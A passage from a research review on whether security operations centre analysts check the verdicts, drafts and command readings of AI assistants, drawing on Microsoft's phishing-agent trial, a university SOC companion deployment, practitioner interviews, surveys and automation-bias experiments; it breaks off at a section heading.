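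The trial was also small. Each analyst saw one planted error of each type, so the 46% and 17% represent about 26 and 9 people. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points for the effect of a false "not malicious" verdict, and −13 to +25 for a false "malicious" one. The trial is therefore good evidence that analysts relied on false "not malicious" verdicts, but it doesn't rule out that they also relied on false "malicious" ones.

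### A thousand reported emails

An aid that causes some analyst errors may still prevent others. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious (about the share in Microsoft's sample), and the agent has a recall of 80% (it flags 96 of the 120 attacks) and a precision of 80% (24 of its 120 "malicious" verdicts are wrong). It would clear the other 24 attacks by mistake, along with 856 harmless emails. According to Bono, these recall and precision figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

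At the trial's error rates, unaided analysts would miss 18% of the 96 attacks and 17% of the 24, or about 21 in all. Analysts who saw the verdicts would miss 12% of the 96 and 46% of the 24, or about 23 in all. The table's last column covers a third arrangement, in which analysts read only the emails that the agent labels malicious.

| Per 1,000 emails | Unaided | Verdicts, analysts read everything | Verdicts, analysts read only "malicious" |
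|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 96 attacks the agent flagged | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Missed, of 24 attacks the agent cleared | 4 | 11 | 24 |
| All attacks missed | 21 | 23 | 36 |
| False alarms | 311 | 133 | 13 |
| Emails read | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 |

If analysts read everything, they miss about as many attacks with the model's verdicts as without them, but raise less than half as many false alarms. Skitka's students also did better overall with an aid that sometimes misled them.

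But analysts miss different attacks when they use the agent. About 4 of the 21 attacks they miss without it are ones it would have wrongly cleared, compared with 11 of the 23 they miss with it. Attackers cannot easily exploit the scattered mistakes of individual analysts, but an attacker who finds a style of email that the agent clears can keep sending it, and nearly half of those emails would also get past the analyst. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't react and that every missed attack does the same harm.

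### Should anyone read the emails that the agent clears?

Bono argues that analysts should not have to review the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, because they mostly agree with them, so the review adds little protection and takes a lot of time. Under the alternative, which Bono calls "resolve-benign", the agent closes those reports itself. The product already works this way, according to Microsoft's documentation. The agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst.

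Analysts in the aware group spent an average of 1.8 minutes on a harmless email, so skipping the 880 cleared emails would save about 26 hours. (Bono's table gives the 1.8 figure in seconds, but the totals for 25 emails only add up if it is in minutes.) If the agent's recall were perfect, as it was in the original sample, checking those emails would prevent no attacks. But that sample had only 11 attacks, and an agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

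With 80% recall, the analysts would catch 13 of the 24 attacks that the agent had cleared, at about two hours each. They would also raise 120 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes 30 minutes, the figure used earlier for an unnecessary escalation, the total comes to about 6.7 hours per attack caught. Reading the cleared emails is therefore worthwhile if a missed attack takes up more time than that on average. The earlier illustration assumed 40 hours, but the average for phishing may well be lower, because an employee who reports an email has probably not fallen for it, though a colleague who received the same email may have.

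The same numbers can therefore support a less comfortable conclusion than Bono's. Using their own judgement, the analysts would have stopped 20 of the 24 attacks that the agent cleared, but seeing its verdicts reduced that to 13. Their checking weakened on the agent's mistakes, which nobody else was likely to catch. Removing the analysts would reduce the 13 to zero. That may be the right decision for a SOC with better uses for 26 hours, but the weakness of aided checking is as much a reason to improve it as to give it up.

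Bono reports no significant loss of recall under resolve-benign with an 80% accurate agent. Recall averaged 79% in the control group and 70% in the aware group, and the gap shrank to 4 points after adjusting for experience. Since Bono had given 3 points either way as an example of an acceptable difference, the result is better described as inconclusive than as showing that resolve-benign does not reduce protection.

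Microsoft has an interest in the outcome because it sells the agent and employs Bono. The trial's main result is that aided analysts found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and about 83% of that gain came from not reading the cleared emails. Microsoft (2026) later told customers that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". That can't be right as worded, because unaided analysts already found about four in five attacks. In the same announcement, the company extended the product from phishing to identity and cloud alerts. The paper does publish the figures that count against its recommendation, and the calculation above depends on them.

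### Were the analysts complacent?

Bono paid the analysts partly by results. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, and their pay depended on how they ranked on points and speed. The top tenth received $85, and most received $35.

Under these rules, copying the agent was an excellent strategy. An analyst who entered every one of its verdicts without checking would have scored 35 points out of 40, and would also have finished first. Based on the trial's error rates, the average score was about 33 in the aware group and 29 in the control group. The analysts who missed the planted attack may have been responding sensibly to the incentives.

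Even a careful analyst had reason to defer to the agent. The agent cleared 20 emails, one of which was an attack. An analyst with the control group's judgement would have suspected about seven of the harmless emails and had an 83% chance of suspecting the attack, so an email that looked suspicious would have been malicious only about 11% of the time. Calling it malicious would have scored 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.89 for agreeing with the agent. Only strong evidence, such as a link to an obviously fake site, would have justified overruling the agent.

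Under the costs used earlier, a missed attack costs 80 times as much as an unnecessary escalation, and the same behaviour would be misuse. The trial shows that analysts rely on a "not malicious" verdict, but whether they rely on it too much depends on the stakes, which were low in the experiment.

As in most of the medical experiments, the answers don't show whether the analysts who missed the attack had looked at the evidence. Bono timed every email but does not report the times for the planted errors separately.

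### Earlier trials of Security Copilot

Microsoft had already tested a task much closer to reading a command line. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials of an assistant built into the company's Defender console, one with 149 novices in October 2023 and one with 147 professionals that winter. Half of each group had the assistant. One of the four tasks was script analysis, in which participants answered multiple-choice questions about scripts an attacker had used. One of the staged attacks involved PowerShell.

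Professionals scored 3.97 out of 5 on the scripts with Copilot and 3.54 without it. Novices scored 3.84 with it and 2.87 without it. Both differences were significant, and they are reasonable evidence that a language model's explanation of a script helps on average, even with 2023 models.

These trials show little about whether analysts checked Copilot's answers, because the researchers reported no planted errors. Professionals with Copilot still lost about a fifth of the marks. Some of their wrong answers may have been Copilot's mistakes that they accepted, and others may have been their own. Novices with Copilot scored higher than professionals without it, which suggests that many of the novices' correct answers came from the tool and that they would have struggled to spot its mistakes.

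The comparison also gave Copilot an advantage, because the professionals had none of their usual tools. In a SOC, an analyst working without Copilot can still use a decoder.

Participants also wrote a summary of the attack, and those with Copilot could paste in its summary. A language model then counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95, compared with 4.67 for those without it. Edelman and colleagues point out that the grader was not instructed to look for unfounded claims, so pasting in a false statement did not lower a participant's content score.

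The novices misjudged how much time the tool saved them. They estimated 38 minutes, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer, partly because some of its members gave up. If users misjudge something as easy to observe as time, they may also misjudge the tool's accuracy.

Dropzone AI reported similar gains from a study of its own product with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In that study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 analysts investigated two alerts 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately with the product than without it.

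### Analysts correcting a draft

Google studied what analysts do when their job is to correct a language model's text. The study, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), involved 18 of the company's analysts, most with more than ten years' experience, and 50 past incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each incident from the investigation's records.

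When 15 of the analysts compared these summaries with ones that colleagues had written, they reported factual errors in the model's version in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. One of the errors made an incident look less serious than it was. The summary gave the impression that the defences had blocked some malware before it could run, when its first stage had run and only the second had failed.

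The analysts then wrote summaries themselves, starting half of them from the model's drafts. They changed a median of 27% of a draft, and reported correcting factual errors at least "somewhat" in 33 of 75 drafts. Summaries took an average of 250 seconds with a draft and 310 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts 77% of the time.

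Analysts seem to have checked the drafts well, since they corrected facts in about the same share of drafts as other comparisons had found to contain errors. They may still have missed some errors, because an analyst could fix one mistake in a draft and leave another, and a reader's preference for the edited version doesn't show how many errors remain in it. About a quarter of the drafts went through with less than 1% changed, and some of those may have been correct already.

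However, the conditions favoured checking. The instructions asked for a factually correct summary, the full records were at hand, and the analysts had no queue of alerts waiting. Even so, several found checking a burden. One said that a draft with invented details took longer to deal with than a blank page because of the fact-checking. In terms of the earlier rule, *k* (the time a check takes) had used up the time that the draft saved.

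### Students and other non-experts

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from the CSIRO group that studied eSentire's logs, reports two smaller studies of people who are not working analysts. In one, 34 people judged emails with help from Llama 2, a small open model. In the other, 24 computer scientists looked for intrusions in network records with help from GPT-4. Everyone judged some items alone and others with the model.

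People found 59% of the intrusions unaided and 75% with GPT-4, which found 50% on its own. Everyone did the unaided items first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The improvement was smaller on the emails, where the order varied.

Across the two tasks, people stuck to a wrong answer despite correct advice 14 times and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 8 times, but they received far more correct advice than wrong advice. About 13% of GPT-4's answers on the intrusion task were wrong. If that figure refers to the 48 sessions that Tariq and colleagues analysed, only about six answers were wrong, and people gave up a correct judgement for five of them. On the emails, about 12 of GPT-4's 138 replies were wrong, and people switched to the wrong answer three times. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people resisted bad advice better on the emails, the task they understood.

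In the email task, the odds that a person followed the model's advice were also nearly five times as high when its conclusion was worded as definite. Deleting "probably" from a guess about a command could therefore make an analyst more likely to act on it, even though the evidence is the same.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security exercises to two focus groups of master's students, 11 working unaided and 10 allowed to use any language model. The group allowed to use models did better on the easy and medium exercises. For one legitimate email, 18% of the unaided students recognized that it was not phishing, compared with 88% of those allowed to use a model. Results on the hardest exercises were mixed.

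The students with language models also gave more uniform answers. When matching four defences to four threats, they all gave the same answer for two of the defences, while the unaided students' answers varied. This uniformity is harmless if the model is right, but in a SOC it would make a second reviewer who asks the same model less useful.

Some students did not use a model even where it was allowed, including on a log-reading exercise, and those who used one tended to answer better. This looks like disuse, although the students who chose to use a model may have been stronger to begin with. Pekaric and colleagues also found that psychological resilience strongly predicted accuracy in the group with language models, but this result deserves little weight because it comes from ten people with nearly identical resilience scores.

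### From an email's verdict to a command's explanation

The asymmetry in Bono's trial probably matters most for command readings. Banstola and colleagues saw something similar in live tickets, where analysts openly contradicted the assistant only to downgrade a "malicious" verdict. If analysts treat a reading that mentions nothing suspicious like a "not malicious" verdict, they will be least likely to check the readings that lead them to close an alert.

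The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Unaided analysts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, so the aware group had plenty of skill that it could fail to use. An analyst who can't read the command she pastes into a chat model may have little such skill. A trial with commands would need a control group with a decoder, help pages and access to the logs, and would have to account for the effort of finding evidence. Bono's analysts had the screenshots and links one click away, whereas a chat model's reading comes with only the original command.

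Bono's analysts also knew how accurate the agent was, a figure that users of a chat model don't have. The verdict was on the main screen and the explanation was in a separate file, so an analyst could follow the verdict without reading the agent's reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence about how much analysts trust the agent's verdicts than about how much its written explanations persuade them.

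The best parallel for the effect of explanations is reverse engineering, in which people work out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, one of them with a language model that could summarise the code. The model nearly doubled the rate at which novices came to understand a program, bringing them level with the experts, who gained almost nothing from it.

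Of the 96 write-ups, 20 described something false about the program, split evenly between people with and without the model. So the model did not increase the number of people who misunderstood the code. However, three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw after the model had suggested it, a kind of error nobody made without the model. All three had spent more than three times as long as average on that code, so they evidently had not just copied the answer. They could read the code but not run it, and reading it did not reveal the mistake. A SOC that measures checking by the time analysts spend would have counted all three as careful.

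These errors were false alarms, and a model's reading of a command can do more damage by leaving something out. But one of the experts admitted to a habit that would matter for both kinds of error: being "prone to try to go faster and be less careful" with the model's help, and missing important details as a result.

Thurner and colleagues have proposed a trial that would come closer. Senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and the researchers would vary whether the model's answers include reasoning, sources or a level of confidence. To test whether analysts check the model's reading of a command line, the trial would need alerts that contain command lines, some readings that wrongly call a command benign, and a record of which tools each analyst opened before deciding. Bono needed more than 100 analysts to detect a 29-point difference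 with one planted error of each type per person. Most SOCs employ fewer analysts than that, so a single SOC would have to plant several errors per analyst.

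## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys in security centres

A single SOC has too few analysts for a trial like Bono's, but researchers can work in one and see how its analysts use a language model's output on real alerts. Banstola and colleagues did this for 14 months at a large university. Their fieldwork gives a good picture of how analysts used the output, but the researchers planted no errors, so it is weak evidence of how many mistakes the analysts would have caught.

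### An AI companion in a university SOC

Two doctoral students joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts, worked regular shifts, and built an assistant based on how they had learned to do the job. Their "companion" takes a ticket, searches the SOC's logs, looks up addresses with outside reputation services, and drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read from the SOC's systems but cannot change anything in them, so an analyst still has to close the ticket. Six other analysts used it on tickets they chose between late April and the end of July 2026. The researchers compared its drafts for 108 tickets with the reports the analysts filed.

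The median draft scored 96.7% against the final report on a measure of shared wording. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they named the same machines and addresses as the draft. The researchers also read the drafts alongside the reports and found that analysts had kept the draft essentially verbatim on 35 tickets, kept part of it on 63, and started again on 10.

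Analysts were less ready to accept the companion's verdicts. They agreed with it on 72 tickets (67%), and almost all the disagreements were in the same direction.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, they made 34 milder. These include all seven outright conflicts, in which the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Analysts overruled none of the 38 benign drafts. More than half of Bono's analysts did overrule a false "not malicious" verdict, but the 38 drafts here may all have been right. Even if one benign draft in fifty is wrong on average, a set of 38 has a nearly even chance of containing no errors. In that case,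 the row in the table would be the same whether analysts checked every draft or none.

### Did the analysts stay vigilant?

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts overtrust AI. They point out that analysts changed verdicts and recommendations, and caught some of the companion's mistakes. In one draft, the companion named a web domain as suspicious, although the domain appeared in neither the alert nor the companion's search results. The draft didn't show this, and the analyst found out only by asking where the domain had come from. In another case, the alert linked to a page about known malware as background reading, and the companion wrote as though it had found that malware on the machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

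The analysts did catch both errors, but analysts who caught only one error in four would still catch two out of two about 6% of the time. Both errors made the activity look more suspicious than the evidence justified. An analyst who reads that a domain is dangerous has a reason to check it, but she has less reason to check a finished report that calls the activity benign. None of the known mistakes made an attack look harmless, which is the kind of mistake that matters most when a model reads commands.

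The researchers had no independent way to find such a mistake. They acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of the companion's accuracy because they had read its reasoning, and they suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. This has not been done, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

The milder verdicts are also weaker evidence of checking than they seem. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 were for alerts that a machine on the campus network had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes an internal machine reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels. This knowledge did not come from the companion, so using it counts as a check, and the benign verdicts were probably right. But attackers use the same service, and knowing that students often set up tunnels does not show who set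 up a particular one. For the rare hostile tunnel, the check's *d* (the chance that it catches the error) is close to zero.

On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the statements of uncertainty in the companion's output and filed a benign verdict. They may have resolved the doubt first. Either way, a second reviewer would see a firm conclusion with no sign of the earlier doubt.

More direct signs of checking are mixed. Analysts sent the companion follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. About half of the requests in those messages probed the evidence, for example by demanding raw data or pointing out a skipped step, while the rest mostly supplied information or asked for a different format. As with eSentire's logs, though, an analyst could check a draft without telling the model. On 51 tickets, nearly half, the final report contained at least one screenshot the analyst had taken, so somebody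 had opened another source. This is the study's best evidence that analysts looked beyond the draft, but it doesn't show whether they were testing the companion's conclusion or filling a gap in the report. On 12 tickets they did have to supply details that the companion's searches had missed.

The conditions favoured careful use. The SOC's managers gave access only to analysts they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. The companion had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk, and the people who had built it worked alongside them. Three analysts supplied 100 of the 108 tickets, and one of them said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues wonder whether analysts would trust it differently if management formally adopted it.

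The fieldwork supports a narrower claim than the researchers' own. These analysts read the drafts and corrected the companion when they thought it too alarmist, but the fieldwork does not show whether they would have noticed a draft that was too reassuring. Bono's result is a reason to worry that they often would not have, since analysts missed 46% of wrongly cleared attacks, compared with 17% without the verdicts.

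### Screenshots of the source

The companion first reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In the four weeks before 28 May, analysts brought it only three tickets. That day, the researchers added a feature that opens the web page behind each lookup and attaches a screenshot. The model handles only text, so it cannot make up an image. Analysts brought the companion 105 tickets over the next nine weeks, and in the last four weeks of the deployment they used it on about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

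The researchers saw first-hand that attitudes changed when the screenshots arrived, and they are probably right that the screenshots mattered. But three tickets are a poor baseline, and other things changed too. Analysts learned to write their own instructions for the companion, and the researchers revised its report layout in July. Drafts from analysts' own instructions had a median reuse score of 98.2%, compared with 69.8% for drafts from the original instructions.

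A screenshot makes checking much faster because the analyst can look at the source without repeating the search. In one exchange, an analyst told the companion that its screenshot of the Defender console showed no results because it had searched only one log. The analyst could spot the mistake because the screenshot also showed the search.

However, analysts in this SOC had always put screenshots in their reports. They kept at least some of the companion's screenshots on 90% of tickets, but a person can attach a screenshot without studying it. We would expect higher use whether screenshots made checking easier or merely made the draft look trustworthy. Experiments on making evidence easier to verify can better distinguish between these explanations.

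The alerts that Banstola and colleagues describe in detail concern network traffic. For a command line, the equivalent evidence would be a decoder's output and the relevant lines of a help page, which would expose a wrong decoding or a misdescribed option. To judge a `whoami` run by a web server, the analyst would also need a screenshot of the parent process, and the companion would have to identify that process as worth looking up.

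### What practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were security engineers, managers and red teamers (staff who test defences by attacking them). The interviewees rated five risks of language models and put over-reliance first in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One security chief said the problem had shifted from false alarms, which older tools mostly raised, to missed attacks.

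The researchers chose the five risks, and they accept that listing them may have made them seem more important. The ranking is still informative because hallucinations (a model's invented or false statements) were on the same list and ranked lower. Participants evidently worried more about people accepting wrong answers than about models producing them.

They gave several reasons why analysts might do so. Some, such as time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and growing familiarity with the tool, match the laboratory findings. Others apply particularly to language models. A model can give a coherent explanation of something false, and an analyst who shares a decision with it may feel less responsible for the outcome. One SOC manager described how people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed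 the change. This account of how complacency grows is plausible, but Thurner and colleagues class it as something the manager anticipated, not something that had happened.

A few participants admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. This is the closest the interviews come to direct evidence about checking, and people have little reason to invent such an admission. It shows that some practitioners sometimes skip the check, but not how many do, how often, or whether the skipped checks would have been worthwhile.

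A few participants also discussed using models to analyse malware, such as obfuscated JavaScript, but considered removing the obfuscation an "unsolvable problem" for the models. Their view may not conflict with practice at eSentire, where command lines made up 31% of analysts' queries, because the participants were different people discussing a harder task, and they were stating an expectation rather than reporting a failed attempt. In tests, models recover simple encoded strings almost perfectly but do badly when a script has three or more layers of obfuscation.

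If analysts share this doubt, they have a reason to check readings of heavily obfuscated commands with particular care. But they are least able to check these readings, because they can't read the commands themselves. Thurner and colleagues see a similar conflict in the interviews, between the view that models help junior staff most and some participants' argument that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors.

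### Forum posts and surveys

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Only 20 described using a model to explain obscure commands or vague error messages. This low count need not conflict with the 31% at eSentire, because people post about what they find interesting or controversial, so they would rarely mention asking a model what a command does.

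Of the 64 posts with an opinion on efficiency, 54 were positive, but of the 58 with an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative. Ten complained about the effort of checking and correcting. One poster, whose employer had replaced an older automation system with a language model, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

Another poster, who claimed to be a senior analyst, endorsed "trust but verify" and reported that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Both statements can be true if the two minutes cover only the model's part of the work. If they also include the analyst's review, they leave little time to verify anything. Nath and colleagues could not confirm posters' jobs or what they meant by "verify".

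Surveys reach more people, but their questions are less precise. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 65% of practitioners said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Another 32% said "never". Some may have good tools, but practitioners whose teams never check the output would also answer "never", because they would not have noticed the errors.

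Most organisations would struggle to tell a skipped check from a real improvement. According to Bromiley, 45% measure AI by the time and cost it saves, but only 25% track recall, the share of real threats it catches. Managers who count only the time saved will record a skipped check as an improvement.

SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, says that 536 practitioners took part in this vendor-sponsored survey and lists fourteen sponsors, including Microsoft and Google. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells an automated "AI SOC analyst". Unflattering results about AI tools do not obviously benefit the sponsors, but they do help SANS sell training.

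ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals and so has an interest in training, surveyed 856 of them who use AI. It found that 63% were spending more time than a year earlier reviewing or validating AI output. This does not rule out complacency, because total checking time can rise while the time spent on each answer falls. If an analyst receives three times as many readings as last year and spends 50% more time checking them, the analyst spends half as much time on each one.

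In the same survey, 24% said that their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the tool produced it, and another 40% said "sometimes". These analysts may be checking too little because of a management decision, which Parasuraman and Riley would call abuse. But their answers may not indicate too little checking, since few people fully understand how any language model produces its output, and an analyst can verify a decoded string without that understanding.

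ISC2 also concludes that 89% of respondents had seen an AI recommendation lead to a wrong outcome. The survey asked who is held accountable when this happens, and ISC2 counted everyone who did not answer that it had never happened. Some respondents may have been describing their employer's policy rather than an incident they had seen, so the true figure could be lower.

### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence of checking

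Few security professionals want to tell a researcher that they close alerts without checking a chatbot's answer. Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate output, even though the interviews were anonymous. ISC2 cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees in general said they had relied on AI output without verifying it. Security staff may check more carefully than other employees, or they may be more embarrassed to admit that they don't.

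Analysts who answer honestly can also be wrong about their own checking. The novices in Microsoft's trial greatly overestimated the time that Copilot had saved them, and a skipped check is harder to remember than a long task. An analyst who says "I always verify" might mean running a decoder, or rereading the model's explanation and finding it sensible.

Thurner's participants also recommended safeguards that they did not use. Nearly all brought up retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. They recommended running models on their own hardware to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models. Cost or lack of expertise could explain these gaps, though neither would explain failing to check a command's help page. Still, the gaps show that practitioners' advice can be far from their practice, so most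 participants' advice to verify a model's output may not reflect what they do themselves.

Interviews and forums are more useful for learning why analysts behave as they do than for measuring how often they do so. They can reveal a closure quota or a company ban that no log would contain.

### Reasons for leaving the model alone

One reason for disuse is that a general-purpose model gives generic answers. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the backups. An analyst who sees this has good reason to distrust the model's judgement of what is normal on the network. Her distrust leads to disuse only if she also stops asking the model what commands do, which it can explain without information about the network.

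Distrust can spread in the same way after a single failure. One Reddit poster asked a model about malware with a made-up name, received a confident description, and concluded that nothing the model said about security could be trusted. This test, in effect a planted error, gives a good reason not to ask that model about unfamiliar names, but it is weaker evidence about the model's readings of commands, because there the model has the command's text to work from.

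Rules about confidential data keep other analysts from using language models. Ten of the posts that Nath and colleagues analysed described employers restricting public models, usually for fear of leaks. An analyst whose employer has blocked a useful tool isn't neglecting it, and the employer may be right that the risk outweighs the help. But a ban can also lead employees to use the models secretly. One security chief in Thurner's study said employees forwarded company data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT. If an analyst had a command line interpreted that way, the SOC's logs would not show the model's reading or whether the analyst had checked it.

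A milder rule lets analysts use a public model if they remove identifying details, but this removes the account and machine names, which analysts often need to judge whether a command belongs there. Banstola's team avoided the problem by running its models inside the SOC, so that no confidential data left the network.

Informal use of AI is common. Bromiley reports that 39% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks with no policy, and SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. On a page promoting the SOC survey, a vendor warns that confident outputs go unchallenged as a result. That may be true, but these figures don't measure it, because having a policy doesn't determine whether an analyst checks a model's reading.

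### Will analysts still be able to check?

Nath and colleagues describe a circular problem in which a SOC needs experienced analysts to supervise a model, but the model takes over the entry-level work that gives analysts their experience. One poster reported that an employer dismissed all eight of its tier 1 staff after automating most of their work, and later gave the remaining task, reviewing phishing emails, to an AI tool.

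An analyst in Thurner's study and a respondent to the SANS survey both predicted a loss of skill, but neither reported one. The analyst compared it to the decline of map reading, which few people can still do well. The respondent, whose team treats its AI as a "digital intern" and checks its work, worried that people who stop practising will lack the skills they need when the AI fails.

In the ISC2 survey, 37% said AI had already reduced hands-on learning at their workplace, and 36% said it had not. Most respondents (62%) did not think it had reduced the need for foundational skills. Analysts may therefore need these skills as much as before but have fewer chances to learn them. However, no study here tested anyone's skills.

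Security centres could use language models to teach analysts as well as to replace them. An international company in Thurner's study uses one to train new staff and certify their skills, and its security chief said this had made training much faster. At another company, junior analysts take their questions to a searchable knowledge base instead of to senior colleagues, who like the extra time. But the senior analysts then have fewer chances to correct the juniors, because they no longer hear their questions.

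A loss of skill would lower *d* even among analysts who remain conscientious. Suppose *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With the earlier illustrative figures for closing an alert, a check is then worth about 19 minutes instead of 38, so a five-minute check is still worthwhile. But an analyst who checks every reading now misses 60% of the errors instead of 20%, and a SOC that only counted checks would not detect the change.

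The analysts in Banstola's study had all learned to close tickets by hand before they got the companion. One of them said the companion left more time for analysing tickets in depth, which could well build skill. The same SOC trains students who stay for one or two years, so within two years nearly everyone there could have had the companion from the start. Testing both groups on a set of commands, with the companion switched off, would give a first measurement of what the later group had not learned.

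## Experiments on getting people to check

Testing analysts with the companion switched off would show which of them can no longer check a reading. Other analysts can check but don't. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried various ways of getting such people to check. They have mostly tested students and online volunteers, counting how many of an aid's errors the participants then catch.

That count alone can't show whether a remedy works, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything, which replaces misuse with disuse. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong readings that analysts catch by *Δc*, raises the share of correct readings that they reject by *Δr*, and adds *m* minutes to each reading. If *E* is the cost of an unnecessary escalation, the remedy pays when

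*q* × *Δc* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *Δr* × *E* + *m*

With the earlier illustrative figures (*q* = 0.02, *L* = 2,400 and *E* = 30), catching ten more of every hundred errors saves an average of 4.8 minutes per reading. If analysts also reject five more of every hundred correct readings, they lose about 1.5 of those minutes, so the remedy must take less than about 3.3 minutes per reading to save time overall. If only one reading in 10,000 is wrong in a way that matters, catching the extra errors saves about 1.5 seconds per reading, and almost any remedy would take longer than that.

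### Seeing the aid fail

People who have only heard that an aid can fail may not act on the warning, so one remedy is to let them see it fail. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed each fault, and students could click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs to test the diagnosis before accepting it. They had all learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them always to cross-check. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

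Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the failure also looked at 97% of the information needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the rest, and did not take significantly longer. A similar reduction in errors for so little extra time would be valuable in a SOC.

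The benefit of an early failure may not last, however. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had experienced the early failure made the error, compared with six of the 22 who hadn't. After twenty correct diagnoses, the numbers were two and three. The experiment was too small to establish that the benefit had faded, but a SOC that shows its analysts one bad reading during induction shouldn't count on the effect a year later.

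Checking more didn't always help, either. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to refute it, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw.

The type of failure matters too. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 23 students used a similar simulator. During training, some of them saw the aid miss two faults, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it as well, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses before. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the warned students had now experienced a real failure.

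Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly, but paid no more attention while the aid was silent. If analysts behave the same way, one who has seen a chat model decode a Base64 string incorrectly may start running the decoder but still never look up the parent process.

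Written reminders are easier to introduce. Skitka tried several in the second flight experiment, in which the aid gave six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no detectable effect. Students told that they could verify the instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones, and those told that they must verify followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group, also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. This was a significant improvement, but these students still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Many chat products display a standing notice that the model can make mistakes, which looks a lot like the "Verify" prompt.

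### Having to answer for the result

Accountability is supposed to make people check because they may have to justify the outcome to someone, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automated cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, though the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, but careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable.

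*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability seems to have helped them compensate for the worse aid. However, people have many more chances to notice errors in an aid that is wrong 40% of the time than in a chat model that misreads one command in fifty.

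In a SOC, telling analysts that they are accountable would change little unless somebody also examined some of their closures.

### Ten minutes by hand

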